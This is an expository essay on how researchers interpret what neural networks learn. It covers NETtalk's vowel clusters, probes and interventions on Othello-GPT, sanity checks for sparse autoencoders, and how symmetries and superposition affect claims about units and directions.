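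Another response was that theories of training explain so little about large models because they lack a theory of the data. Simon and colleagues agree that such a theory is needed, but they also want a theory of how networks learn. Modular addition supports their view, since Wang's derivation uses properties of both the data (the shifts in the addition table) and the network (the squared term in the units' response).

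Explaining known results isn't a weakness in itself. Einstein's theory explained the already known extra 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbital precession without adjustable parameters. Explanations of scaling laws are weaker because they still take their exponents from the data they are meant to explain. Theories of small networks have done better. Varma's group predicted that a network could go back to memorizing before anyone had seen it happen. For large language models, the critics are largely right so far.

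### Which of them are second-order theories?

Learning mechanics is a research programme rather than a single theory, so each part must be assigned its own level of explanation, based on what it explains.

| Account | What it explains | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Saxe | Why strong patterns appear before weak ones | First-order theory of training |
| Michaud; Sharma and Kaplan | Why the loss falls as a power of size | First-order theories of the scaling law |
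| Varma and colleagues | Why adding replaces memorizing, and with how much data | Second-order |
| Morwani and colleagues | Why circles beat other ways of adding | Second-order, for idealized networks |
| He and colleagues | How frequencies grow, and why a unit ends up with a particular one | First-order for the growth, second-order for the finished unit |
| Wang and colleagues | Why addition leads to waves and XOR to Hadamard patterns | Second-order, while the weights are small |

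None of the second-order theories does for circles everything that general relativity does for Newton's theory. Varma's theory has a clear boundary, the critical amount of data, but doesn't distinguish circles from other ways of adding. Morwani's rules out the other ways of adding, but does so without following the course of training. Wang's comes closest, because it starts from the data and the rule for changing the weights, and it picks out different patterns for a different task. However, it doesn't yet predict when in training its approximation will fail.

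Nobody has a comparable account of why Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. Wang's derivation requires knowing how often each answer occurs with each input, which is easy to state for an addition table. For Claude's training text, we would first have to decide what counts as an input, and sums are only a small part of that text.

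## Whose categories describe the network

An addition table has built-in categories for its two inputs and the answer. Most training data has no built-in categories, so researchers have to supply their own when they describe a network. They can easily mistake these for categories they found inside the network.

In 1984 the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a cart with two light sensors at the front and a separate motor for each back wheel. Each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side, and more light makes the motor turn faster. If there is a lamp ahead on the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel speeds up, and the cart swings left and accelerates towards the lamp. Someone watching would probably say that the cart attacks lamps, and that description predicts where the cart will go if someone moves the lamp. But only two wires connect the cart's sensors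 to its motors, and neither wire stands for a lamp or an attack.

### Clancey's frame-of-reference problem

In *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, Clancey (1989) argued that artificial intelligence researchers kept making this mistake about their own programs. He distinguished between the designer's assumptions about what the world contains, how a machine and its surroundings affect each other, and the patterns an observer sees in the machine's behaviour. When someone says a robot knows where the door is, they are describing its behaviour, and the robot may contain nothing that corresponds to a door.

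Clancey asked of each program who owns its representations and where its knowledge is. The robots and programs of his day suggested four answers to the question about knowledge:

| Where the knowledge is | Example |
|---|---|
| In the robot's memory | Programs that store a map of the world and use it to make plans |
| In the designer's specification | Stanley Rosenschein's robots, whose circuits come from a statement of how the machine's states should relate to its surroundings |
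| In the robot's dealings with its surroundings | Philip Agre's game-playing program, which keeps track of "the ice cube I just kicked" and has no full map |
| In the observer's description | Harold Cohen's drawing program AARON |

AARON, a computer program, drew people standing in gardens. Viewers saw depth in the drawings, with some figures behind others, but the program never planned a whole scene or kept a picture of one. It followed rules about the flat page, such as how to find enough space for the next figure. A critic could accurately describe the depth in the drawings and still be wrong about how AARON made them.

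Clancey concluded that most existing models of thinking were an observer's descriptions of behaviour, not the mechanisms that caused it. He also quoted Niels Bohr's view that physics concerns only what we can say about nature, and held that no program's categories are objective, because a designer chose them. The cart doesn't support such a strong conclusion. "Wire" and "motor" are also an observer's words, but if we cut the wire from the left sensor, the right wheel stops, as we would expect from a description in those words, whereas we can't cut out the attack in a comparable way.

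Neural networks seemed to avoid the problem, since nobody decides in advance what their hidden units stand for. Clancey hoped that such networks would lead to machines that form their own categories.

### The vowels in NETtalk

NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1986, seemed to be such a machine. It learned to pronounce English text. Its input layer had seven groups of 29 units, one group for each of seven neighbouring characters. One unit in each group switched on to indicate a particular letter, a punctuation mark or the gap between words. The network had to pronounce the middle character, using the other six as context. A hidden layer connected the input to an output layer of 26 units, with 23 for features of articulation, such as whether the lips close, and three for stress and syllable boundaries.

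After training on 50,000 words, NETtalk got about 95 per cent of its training material right and 78 per cent of new material. Rosenberg and Sejnowski then grouped the inputs that produced similar activity in the hidden layer. The inputs fell into two main groups, vowels and consonants, and did so again when the network started from different random weights. Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski took this as evidence that the network had found this organization by itself.

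Verschure, in *Connectionist explanation*, checked whether the distinction was already there before training. The designers had published the output code for each sound in alphabetical order. He listed the vowels and consonants separately, and the two lists turned out to have little in common. Four of the codes show why:

| Sound | Output features |
|---|---|
| The first vowel in "Pete" | Front 1, high, tensed |
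| The vowel in "bake" | Front 2, medium, tensed |
| The *b* in "bet" | Stop, labial, voiced |
| The *p* in "pet" | Stop, labial, unvoiced |

The codes for *b* and *p* differ in two output units, while the codes for *b* and the vowel in "Pete" differ in six. Of the 24 features, only eight are used for both consonants and vowels, and these are usually rare in one of the two groups. "Voiced", for example, appears in 21 consonants and one vowel. Verschure estimates that the features that code about 95 per cent of the vowels code only about 5 per cent of the consonants, and vice versa. Only four of the 51 symbols depart from this division. One of them, for a consonant in "logic", has only vowel features, so in NETtalk it was effectively a vowel.

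The hidden layer had to produce very different outputs for vowels and consonants, so its activity predictably fell into two groups. Different starting weights gave the same groups because the output codes were the same each time.

### Sonar echoes and Donald Duck

Verschure's next example was a network that Paul Gorman and Sejnowski trained in 1988 to tell the sonar echoes of metal cylinders from those of rocks. The input was the strength of the echo at different frequencies, and the output was [1, 0] for a cylinder and [0, 1] for a rock. With 24 hidden units, the network was 99.8 per cent accurate. Gorman and Sejnowski expected to name what the hidden units responded to, as with NETtalk, but they couldn't. A single unit could encode several features at once, and some of the variation it captured didn't break down into separate features.

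Verschure takes this to confirm that categories appear in the hidden layer only if the designer has already described the task in those categories. But the network must have used some difference between the echoes to sort them so well. The designers' lack of a word for that difference is not evidence that the network had no categories of its own.

His last example is a network of eight units that represents Donald Duck's memory of his nephews. The designer gives each nephew a pattern of activations:

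$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Louie} &= (+1,+1,+1,+1,-1,-1,-1,-1)\\
\text{Dewey} &= (+1,+1,-1,-1,+1,+1,-1,-1)\\
\text{Huey} &= (+1,-1,+1,-1,+1,-1,+1,-1)
\end{aligned}
$$

After 150 rounds of training, Verschure looked for the eigenvectors of the weights, the patterns that the weights only rescale. Three of them accounted for 76, 19 and 5 per cent of the variation in the weights, and the other five accounted for none. Apart from small errors and a reversed sign, the three matched the patterns for Dewey, Louie and Huey.

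We can see why from the simplest learning rule, which strengthens the weight between two units whenever their activations have the same sign. If $\mathbf{p}_1$, $\mathbf{p}_2$ and $\mathbf{p}_3$ are the three patterns, this rule produces the weights

$$W = c_1\mathbf{p}_1\mathbf{p}_1^{\top}+c_2\mathbf{p}_2\mathbf{p}_2^{\top}+c_3\mathbf{p}_3\mathbf{p}_3^{\top},$$

where the constants reflect how strongly the network has learned each pattern. Any two of the nephews' patterns agree in four places and disagree in four, so multiplying them entry by entry and adding up gives zero. Therefore $W\mathbf{p}_1 = 8c_1\mathbf{p}_1$, and likewise for the others. The patterns are bound to come out as they went in.

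But this depends on how Verschure chose them. Suppose instead that a network with four units learns $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,1,-1)$ equally well. The same calculation gives the eigenvectors $(1,1,1,0)$ and $(0,0,0,1)$. The first is three times as strong as the second. It represents what the two patterns share, and the second represents how they differ, much like the average bird and the difference between canaries and robins in Saxe's theory. The designer's patterns determine both eigenvectors, but neither eigenvector is one of those patterns.

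### What the designers did not put in

Verschure calls the usual interpretation of these networks a category error because it mistakes the designer's categories for the network's. He argues that models such as NETtalk and Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network "only echo the symbolic regularities the designer has put in".

This is right about NETtalk's vowels but too strong as a general rule. The output codes contain many other regularities, such as the difference between voiced and unvoiced consonants, and training determines which of them dominate the hidden layer. Verschure concedes that a network can reveal regularities its designers hadn't noticed, though he adds that the designers could have found them faster by looking at the codes directly, as he did. That is true with 51 symbols, but nobody can sort the trillions of words in a language model's training text by hand.

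Retraining NETtalk with a separate output unit for each sound would be a more decisive test. Any two sounds would then differ in exactly two units, so the output code would no longer make some sounds more alike than others. If the hidden layer still separated vowels from consonants, the distinction would have to come from the letters and the way English uses them.

### A board that appears nowhere in the data

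A later network nearly meets this demand. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-tile board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

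The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves such as "A4". Its vocabulary had one token for each of the 60 tiles on which players can place a disc (the four centre tiles start full). The data contained no description of the board, colours or rules. The network had eight layers with lists of 512 activations. Its main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves.

After training, Othello-GPT's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that begin with the move C5. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

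They then used probes to look for the board. A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen property off a network's activations, in this case whether each tile was black, white or empty. A linear probe scores each answer with a weighted sum of the activations. At the network's best layer, it misclassified 20.4 per cent of the tiles. A probe with a hidden layer of its own misclassified only 1.7 per cent.

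A probe with a hidden layer can do some calculation of its own, so it might have worked out the board from traces of the moves. To check this, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights. This probe was wrong about at least 25.4 per cent of the tiles, hardly better than a linear probe on the same network. So the probe could not have reconstructed the board without the trained weights.

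Even on a random network, a probe does much better than answering "empty" every time, which is wrong for 47 per cent of the tiles. It can do so because the network's activations still carry some information about which moves came earlier, and a tile is occupied once someone has played on it. A probe that recognized every empty tile and guessed the colour of the others at random would be wrong about 23.5 per cent of the time. The probe on the random network comes close to this error rate, and so, surprisingly, does the linear probe on the trained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

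### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe can read the board after all if it looks for different categories. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. These are their best accuracies on the same trained network:

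| Probe | Categories | Tiles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A short calculation shows why the choice of words matters so much. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $t$ be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are equal. Suppose the network stores $m$ and $t$ along separate directions. A linear probe for black then has to use a score of the form

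$$\alpha m+\beta t+c,$$

which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases in which the disc is black have scores of $\alpha+\beta+c$ and $-\alpha-\beta+c$. These add up to $2c$, so $c$ must be positive. The two white cases also add up to $2c$, so $c$ must be negative. No linear probe can satisfy both requirements. Telling whether $m$ and $t$ differ is the same task as in the toy networks with two inputs, which needed hidden units to solve it, and so does a probe for black.

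Li and colleagues' results were correct, but their successful probe was itself converting the network's categories into the researchers' own. Part of the complication came from the observers' standpoint, as it does with the motion of Mars seen from the Earth.

"Mine" and "yours" also suit the task better than "black" and "white", because one rule for legal moves then covers both players, instead of a separate rule for each. This is probably why training favours them. They are still an observer's words, however, since the network predicts both players' moves and doesn't play for either.

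### Changing the board inside the network

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so both groups also changed the activations to see whether the predicted moves would change.

Li and colleagues took a game in progress and chose one disc to flip. They used gradient descent to change the network's activations, not its weights, until their probe's output switched to the other colour. They had to repeat this in several layers, because the next layer sometimes changed the disc back. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It also worked on boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, so the network could not have copied its answers from training games. On those boards,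 the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" without gradient descent, by adding the probe's "mine" direction for that tile to the activations at every layer. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

They also found signs of how the network computes the board state. Some attention heads attend only to every other move, so each picks out either the current player's moves or the opponent's. Heads in the first layer pass on which tiles have been played, and the direction they write for a played tile is nearly opposite to the probe's direction for "empty". Unexpectedly, the network also represents which discs the latest move flipped.

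The board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about move 30, the network sometimes computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this becomes more common towards the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler procedure may be enough when few tiles are empty. But editing the network's internal board still works late in the game, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use more than one method.

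Later work has mostly supported their account. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) applies a different method to seven families of language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that training on lists of moves can produce a model of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the mine-and-yours probe as more than 99 per cent accurate from the end of the fourth layer.

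The most informative exception is a network with only one layer and one attention head. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that it makes legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. A linear probe reads the board from it about as well as from the first layer of a larger network, but the small network does not use this information to choose its moves, whereas a network with four layers and one head per layer does. An accurate probe therefore does not establish that a network uses a category.

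Probes also detect only the features researchers think to test for. If nobody had thought of "mine" and "yours", the probes for black and white would never have revealed those categories. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) notes that a linear probe measures how accessible a feature is but doesn't separate it from others that overlap with it.

### Features of a network that has learned nothing

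Sparse autoencoders are meant to remove this dependence on the researcher's questions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels such as "black" or "mine" to rebuild each list of activations from a few directions chosen out of a large set. The directions still need names afterwards, and there are usually tens of thousands, so researchers leave this to a language model. It reads passages in which a direction is most active and describes what they have in common.

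To score a description, a language model takes passages with certain words marked and predicts whether the direction is active on those words. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this score depends on what the network has learned. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of them:

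1. the trained network
2. the network as it was before training
3. a network with random weights, matched in average and spread to the trained ones
4. the same, except that it kept the trained network's lists of numbers for each token
5. the trained network with fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that the same word looked different every time

For the largest model, the scores of the trained network and the three random ones overlapped. Only the version with scrambled tokens scored near 0.5. In many cases, measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations also did not clearly separate trained from random networks.

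The random networks owe their scores mainly to single words. In the untrained version of the largest model, one direction in layer 12 was active on the word "trainers", whether it meant people or shoes. That is easy to describe and easy to check. The word reaches layer 12 because random weights don't destroy the information in their input. Suppose the activations are $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero. After multiplication by any weights $W$, they are

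$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\mathbf{z}.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are active. Real networks also have thresholds, and in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random networks with thresholds might even make the activations sparser.

One measure did separate the networks. For each direction, they calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens:

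$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $i$. A direction that is active on a single word has $H=0$, and one that is equally active on four has $H=2$. In the trained networks, $H$ rose from layer to layer. In the random networks it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way. Only the trained network had directions that were active on many different words and still fitted their descriptions well. In layer 8, for example, one was active on words in phrases about economic development.

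Heap and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one family of models. They don't claim that autoencoders miss what trained networks learn, only that a high average score doesn't show that the autoencoders have found it. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that such scores did distinguish trained one-layer networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap between trained and random networks in their smallest models. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that useful ideas in chess don't correspond to single moves the way meanings correspond to words.

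According to a comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Karvonen and others accepted the results but thought they were partly due to how the descriptions were written and scored. The commenter wasn't surprised that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model. This is the same complaint Verschure made about NETtalk, except that the regularity here comes from the text instead of a designer's code.

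Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, its directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move, but only while their cosine similarity to those values was at least 0.8. In a third, what made each direction active was random. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3, the partly random autoencoders did nearly as well as ordinary ones:

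| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading off concepts from a few directions | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These controls are not completely random, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length free to change, and the rest of the autoencoder still learns. But Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of these directions, mainly the most common ones, while accounting for 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can evidently describe activations well in categories that had no part in producing them.

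### How to tell whose category it is

Before concluding that a network has learned a category, researchers should look for that category in the data and in the codes they chose for inputs and outputs. For NETtalk, this check required only rearranging a table. They should also look for the category in a network with random weights. The result of that comparison can depend on the score used, because an average can hide a difference that shows in the spread across tokens.

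If a category can be read from a random network, training wasn't needed to make it readable, but the trained network may still use it. Testing whether it does requires an intervention. For example, even a random Othello-GPT retains much of the information about which tiles are occupied, yet erasing a disc in the trained network changes its moves exactly as the rules require.

Researchers also need to control for what a probe can learn by itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave each word an arbitrary label and trained probes to predict it. Probes with hidden layers often predicted these labels well, so their accuracy on parts of speech was weak evidence that the network represented parts of speech. A better probe does well on the real property and badly on the arbitrary labels.

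Interventions may not settle which of two related categories a network uses. Li and colleagues edited the board in terms of black and white, Nanda and colleagues in terms of mine and yours, and their error rates were almost the same. On any given turn, changing a white disc to black is the same edit as changing its owner. The difference appears when we use one fixed direction throughout the game. Adding the "mine" direction for a tile makes its disc black on black's turn and white on white's, so an edit that always makes the disc black has to reverse direction every turn.

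## How coordinates and measures change the facts recorded

A direction such as "mine" is recorded as a list of numbers, one for each axis of the space of activations. The same direction would have a different list if other axes were used. A file of weights comes with one set of axes, the individual units. Whether those axes mean anything depends on the network's design.

### Turning the axes

Suppose a layer has two units and stores two features of a text: $x$, how much it is about sport, and $y$, how much it is about money. The sport feature lies along $(1,1)$ and the money feature along $(1,-1)$, so the activations are

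$$\mathbf{h} = x\,(1,1)+y\,(1,-1) = (x+y,\; x-y).$$

Both units respond to both features, and a researcher who looked at one unit at a time would find two muddled detectors. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates

$$\mathbf{h}' = \left(\frac{h_1-h_2}{\sqrt2},\; \frac{h_1+h_2}{\sqrt2}\right) = (\sqrt2\,y,\; \sqrt2\,x),$$

and now each axis carries one feature.

If the next layer only multiplies and adds, nothing in the network's behaviour favours either set of axes. Say the next layer computes $\tfrac12h_1+\tfrac12h_2$, which is $x$. A network that stored $\mathbf{h}'$ instead could use the weights $0$ and $1/\sqrt2$ and would also output $x$. In general, if $R$ is the rotation and $W$ the next layer's weights, then

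$$(WR^{-1})(R\mathbf{h}) = W\mathbf{h}.$$

A threshold removes this freedom. The most common kind, a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. For $x=1$ and $y=3$, the original activations are $(4,-2)$. The ReLU changes them to $(4,0)$, and the output is 2. Along the turned axes, the activations are about $(4.24, 1.41)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged because neither is negative, and the output is 1. The two networks therefore compute different functions.

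Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that a layer has a privileged basis if something in its design, such as a threshold, makes its axes special. They usually reserve the word "neuron" for such an axis. Features may still lie at an angle to privileged axes, as they do in the example, but it at least makes sense to ask what a single unit responds to.

The axes of a language model's residual stream are not arbitrary in practice, even though the stream has no thresholds of its own to single them out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) rules out rounding errors and the step that normalizes the activations as causes, and tentatively attributes the effect to Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent slopes. If the slopes for two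 weights are 3 and 1, ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in the ratio 3 to 1 whichever axes we use, while Adam's first step moves both by the same amount. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the slopes along them are 1.41 and 2.83. Adam again takes equal steps along these axes, which moves only the first weight in the original coordinates.

A follow-up, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, tests this by rotating the weights, training the network, and then undoing the rotation. Ordinary gradient descent produces the same network as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. So a basis can be special because of how a network was trained, even if nothing in the network's design requires it.

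### Changes that leave the behaviour alone

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, collect the changes to a network's weights that have no effect on its output. These are the main ones:

| Part of the network | Change | What compensates for it |
|---|---|---|
| Layers without thresholds | Any invertible mixing of the units | The inverse mixing in the next layer |
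| Layers whose units all have the same threshold function | Reordering the units | Reordering the next layer's weights to match |
| ReLU units | Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number | Dividing its outgoing weights by that number |
| Units with an S-shaped tanh response | Reversing the sign of the incoming weights | Reversing the sign of the outgoing weights |
| Attention heads | Any invertible mixing of the numbers with which a token searches for others | The inverse mixing of the numbers it compares them with |

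The toy network that detects whether $a$ and $b$ differ can illustrate rescaling:

$$a+b-2\max(0,\,a+b-1) \;=\; a+b-0.2\max(0,\,10a+10b-10).$$

The outgoing weight has shrunk from 2 to 0.2, but the output is the same for every input. The weight's size depends on the choice of scale, so it doesn't measure the unit's importance.

There are many such rewritings. A layer of $d$ ReLU units has one free scale for each unit and $d!$ possible orderings, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out. For the 512 hidden units of the network that adds modulo 113, the number of orderings has 1,167 digits.

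*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) discusses networks with further symmetries, and *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) gives an example with four ReLU units whose incoming weights point in directions 90 degrees apart. Because $\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)=z$, subtracting the output of one unit from that of the opposite unit recovers the original number, so the whole network can reproduce its two inputs. It can do this with the four directions rotated together by any angle, although ReLUs normally rule out rotation.

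According to *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026), a quantity that changes while the function stays the same is a property of the particular weights, not of the learned function. A claim about a single weight or unit therefore needs to include its basis and scale. For example, "Unit 7 detects sport" may be true of one set of weights but false of another that computes the same function.

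Similarity between activations has the same weakness. Researchers usually measure it by the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations. The directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. If we triple the first coordinate and divide the next layer's first weight by 3, they become $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, whose cosine of 0.8 makes two unrelated features look closely related.

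Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made changes of this sort to trained networks. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the cosines shifted by 0.13 on average, while every prediction stayed the same. In one that classifies small photographs, they shifted by 0.05. Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change, and found an overlap of about 0.72. He describes this for the digits as roughly 28 per cent of neighbours changing, but his measure divides the number of shared neighbours by the number on either list, so about eight of the ten stayed. Cain applied the change to finished activations, which adds a step that the original design didn't have. Training might never produce the distorted version, but the experiment shows that a network's behaviour doesn't determine its cosines.

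### More features than axes

Turning the axes separated sport from money because there were two features and two units. A language model presumably needs far more features than it has units. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors proposed that networks store the extra ones in superposition, with more feature directions than dimensions.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, for example $(1,0)$, $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. A feature's reading is the dot product of its direction with the activations. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. If the first two are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which still show which features are present, but at half their true strength. Superposition therefore causes little error when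 features are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

Elhage and colleagues found this trade-off in small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. The researchers caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

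No rotation can give each of five features its own axis in a plane. Describing the plane by its features takes more directions than dimensions, which is why sparse autoencoders choose from such a large set. For activations $\mathbf{x}$, an autoencoder computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}},$$

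where $\sigma$ is a threshold function that keeps the entries of $\mathbf{f}$ from being negative and sets most of them to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the proposed directions, and $\mathbf{f}$ lists how strongly each is active. Training minimizes the squared error between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active directions small. The researcher chooses how many directions there are in total and how many may be active at once. Both choices affect the result.

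### Do the directions depend on the dictionary?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether there is a right size for the dictionary, the researchers' term for the set of directions. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units cannot be split further.

One study trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, each with a dictionary of between 768 and 98,304 directions. It then added directions from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Directions with no close match in the smaller dictionary usually reduced its error, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information. Of the 1,536 directions in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no match in the smallest with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, including one that was active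 on the phrase "make sure".

The larger dictionaries had a different fault. Suppose activations represent three shapes, each in one of three colours. A dictionary of six directions describes a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can describe each combination with a single direction, so a penalty on active directions favours it, although it captures no additional information.

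To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a first one. It described each with about four of its own 2,304 directions. The direction for Albert Einstein was split into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given such a list and five candidate directions, a language model picked the original 73 per cent of the time. However, the second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the parts it found, though real, leave out a good deal of the original.

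The set of directions a sparse autoencoder finds is not unique either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In a dictionary of about 131,000 directions for Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the directions reappeared. The overlap was greater with an older kind of autoencoder.

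Some of this disagreement is less serious than the percentage suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the directions that recur carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. Those that don't recur matter little individually and are mostly active on rare surface details of the text. In artificial data, groups of unstable directions also spanned the same plane, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, in every run. Two autoencoders could then agree on the plane but disagree on the axes within it, as two people might disagree on the units in the example of sport and money.

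Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the most direct reply to Leask in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that activations are sums of a few feature directions from a fixed list, with at most $K$ active at a time. They prove that if the features occur in every combination, with strengths that vary freely enough, no dictionary can describe all the activations exactly using fewer than $K$ entries at a time, and any dictionary shorter than the true list sometimes needs at least $2K$.

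The condition on strengths distinguishes this theorem from Leask's example. A single "blue square" direction is enough if blue and square always come in the same proportion, but it can't describe an activation with twice as much blue as square.

If the theory holds, an autoencoder that is too small should still find the most common true directions, and larger ones should keep them. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that summarizes it. About 70 per cent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 directions. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was at most 15 per cent.

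A direction may split into narrower ones largely because the limit on active directions is set too low. A direction for words beginning with "a" became less accurate in medium-sized dictionaries, as narrower directions took over some of its words, and then recovered in the largest. The drop disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active directions as the largest.

These results conflict with Leask's less than the two titles do. A dictionary of 1,536 directions that kept all 768 from a smaller one would still have 768 new ones, so 657 without a match is no sign of instability. Both groups agree that small dictionaries are incomplete, but they disagree about whether large ones would reach a level where nothing splits or combines, and neither has shown this for a model that writes text. Peng's matches are also fairly loose. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of 46 degrees, which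 is far closer than chance in thousands of dimensions, but a direction's meaning could still change somewhat.

### Dividing the weights instead

Another group of researchers has stopped looking for the right directions for the activations and divides the weights into parts instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues that mechanisms must be in the weights, because the weights carry out everything the network does. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) looks for the same kind of parts by a different method. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a third version to a whole language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million weights.

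They write each matrix of weights as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}.$$

Each piece measures the activations along one direction, $\mathbf{v}_c$, and writes the result along another, $\mathbf{u}_c$. The pieces, plus a separate term for any remainder, must add up to the original weights. As few pieces as possible should be necessary on any one input, and the others should be able to be switched off, wholly or partly, in any combination.

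The last requirement discourages splitting one mechanism into many pieces. Suppose the method cut a mechanism into a hundred narrow pieces, each marked as necessary on only a few inputs. On an input that needs only one piece, switching off the other ninety-nine would do no harm. But the test also leaves many of them on in some cases, and their contributions then add up to an output that is too large and points in the wrong direction. Consistent with this, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available eightfold. In the activation-based methods they compared it with, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

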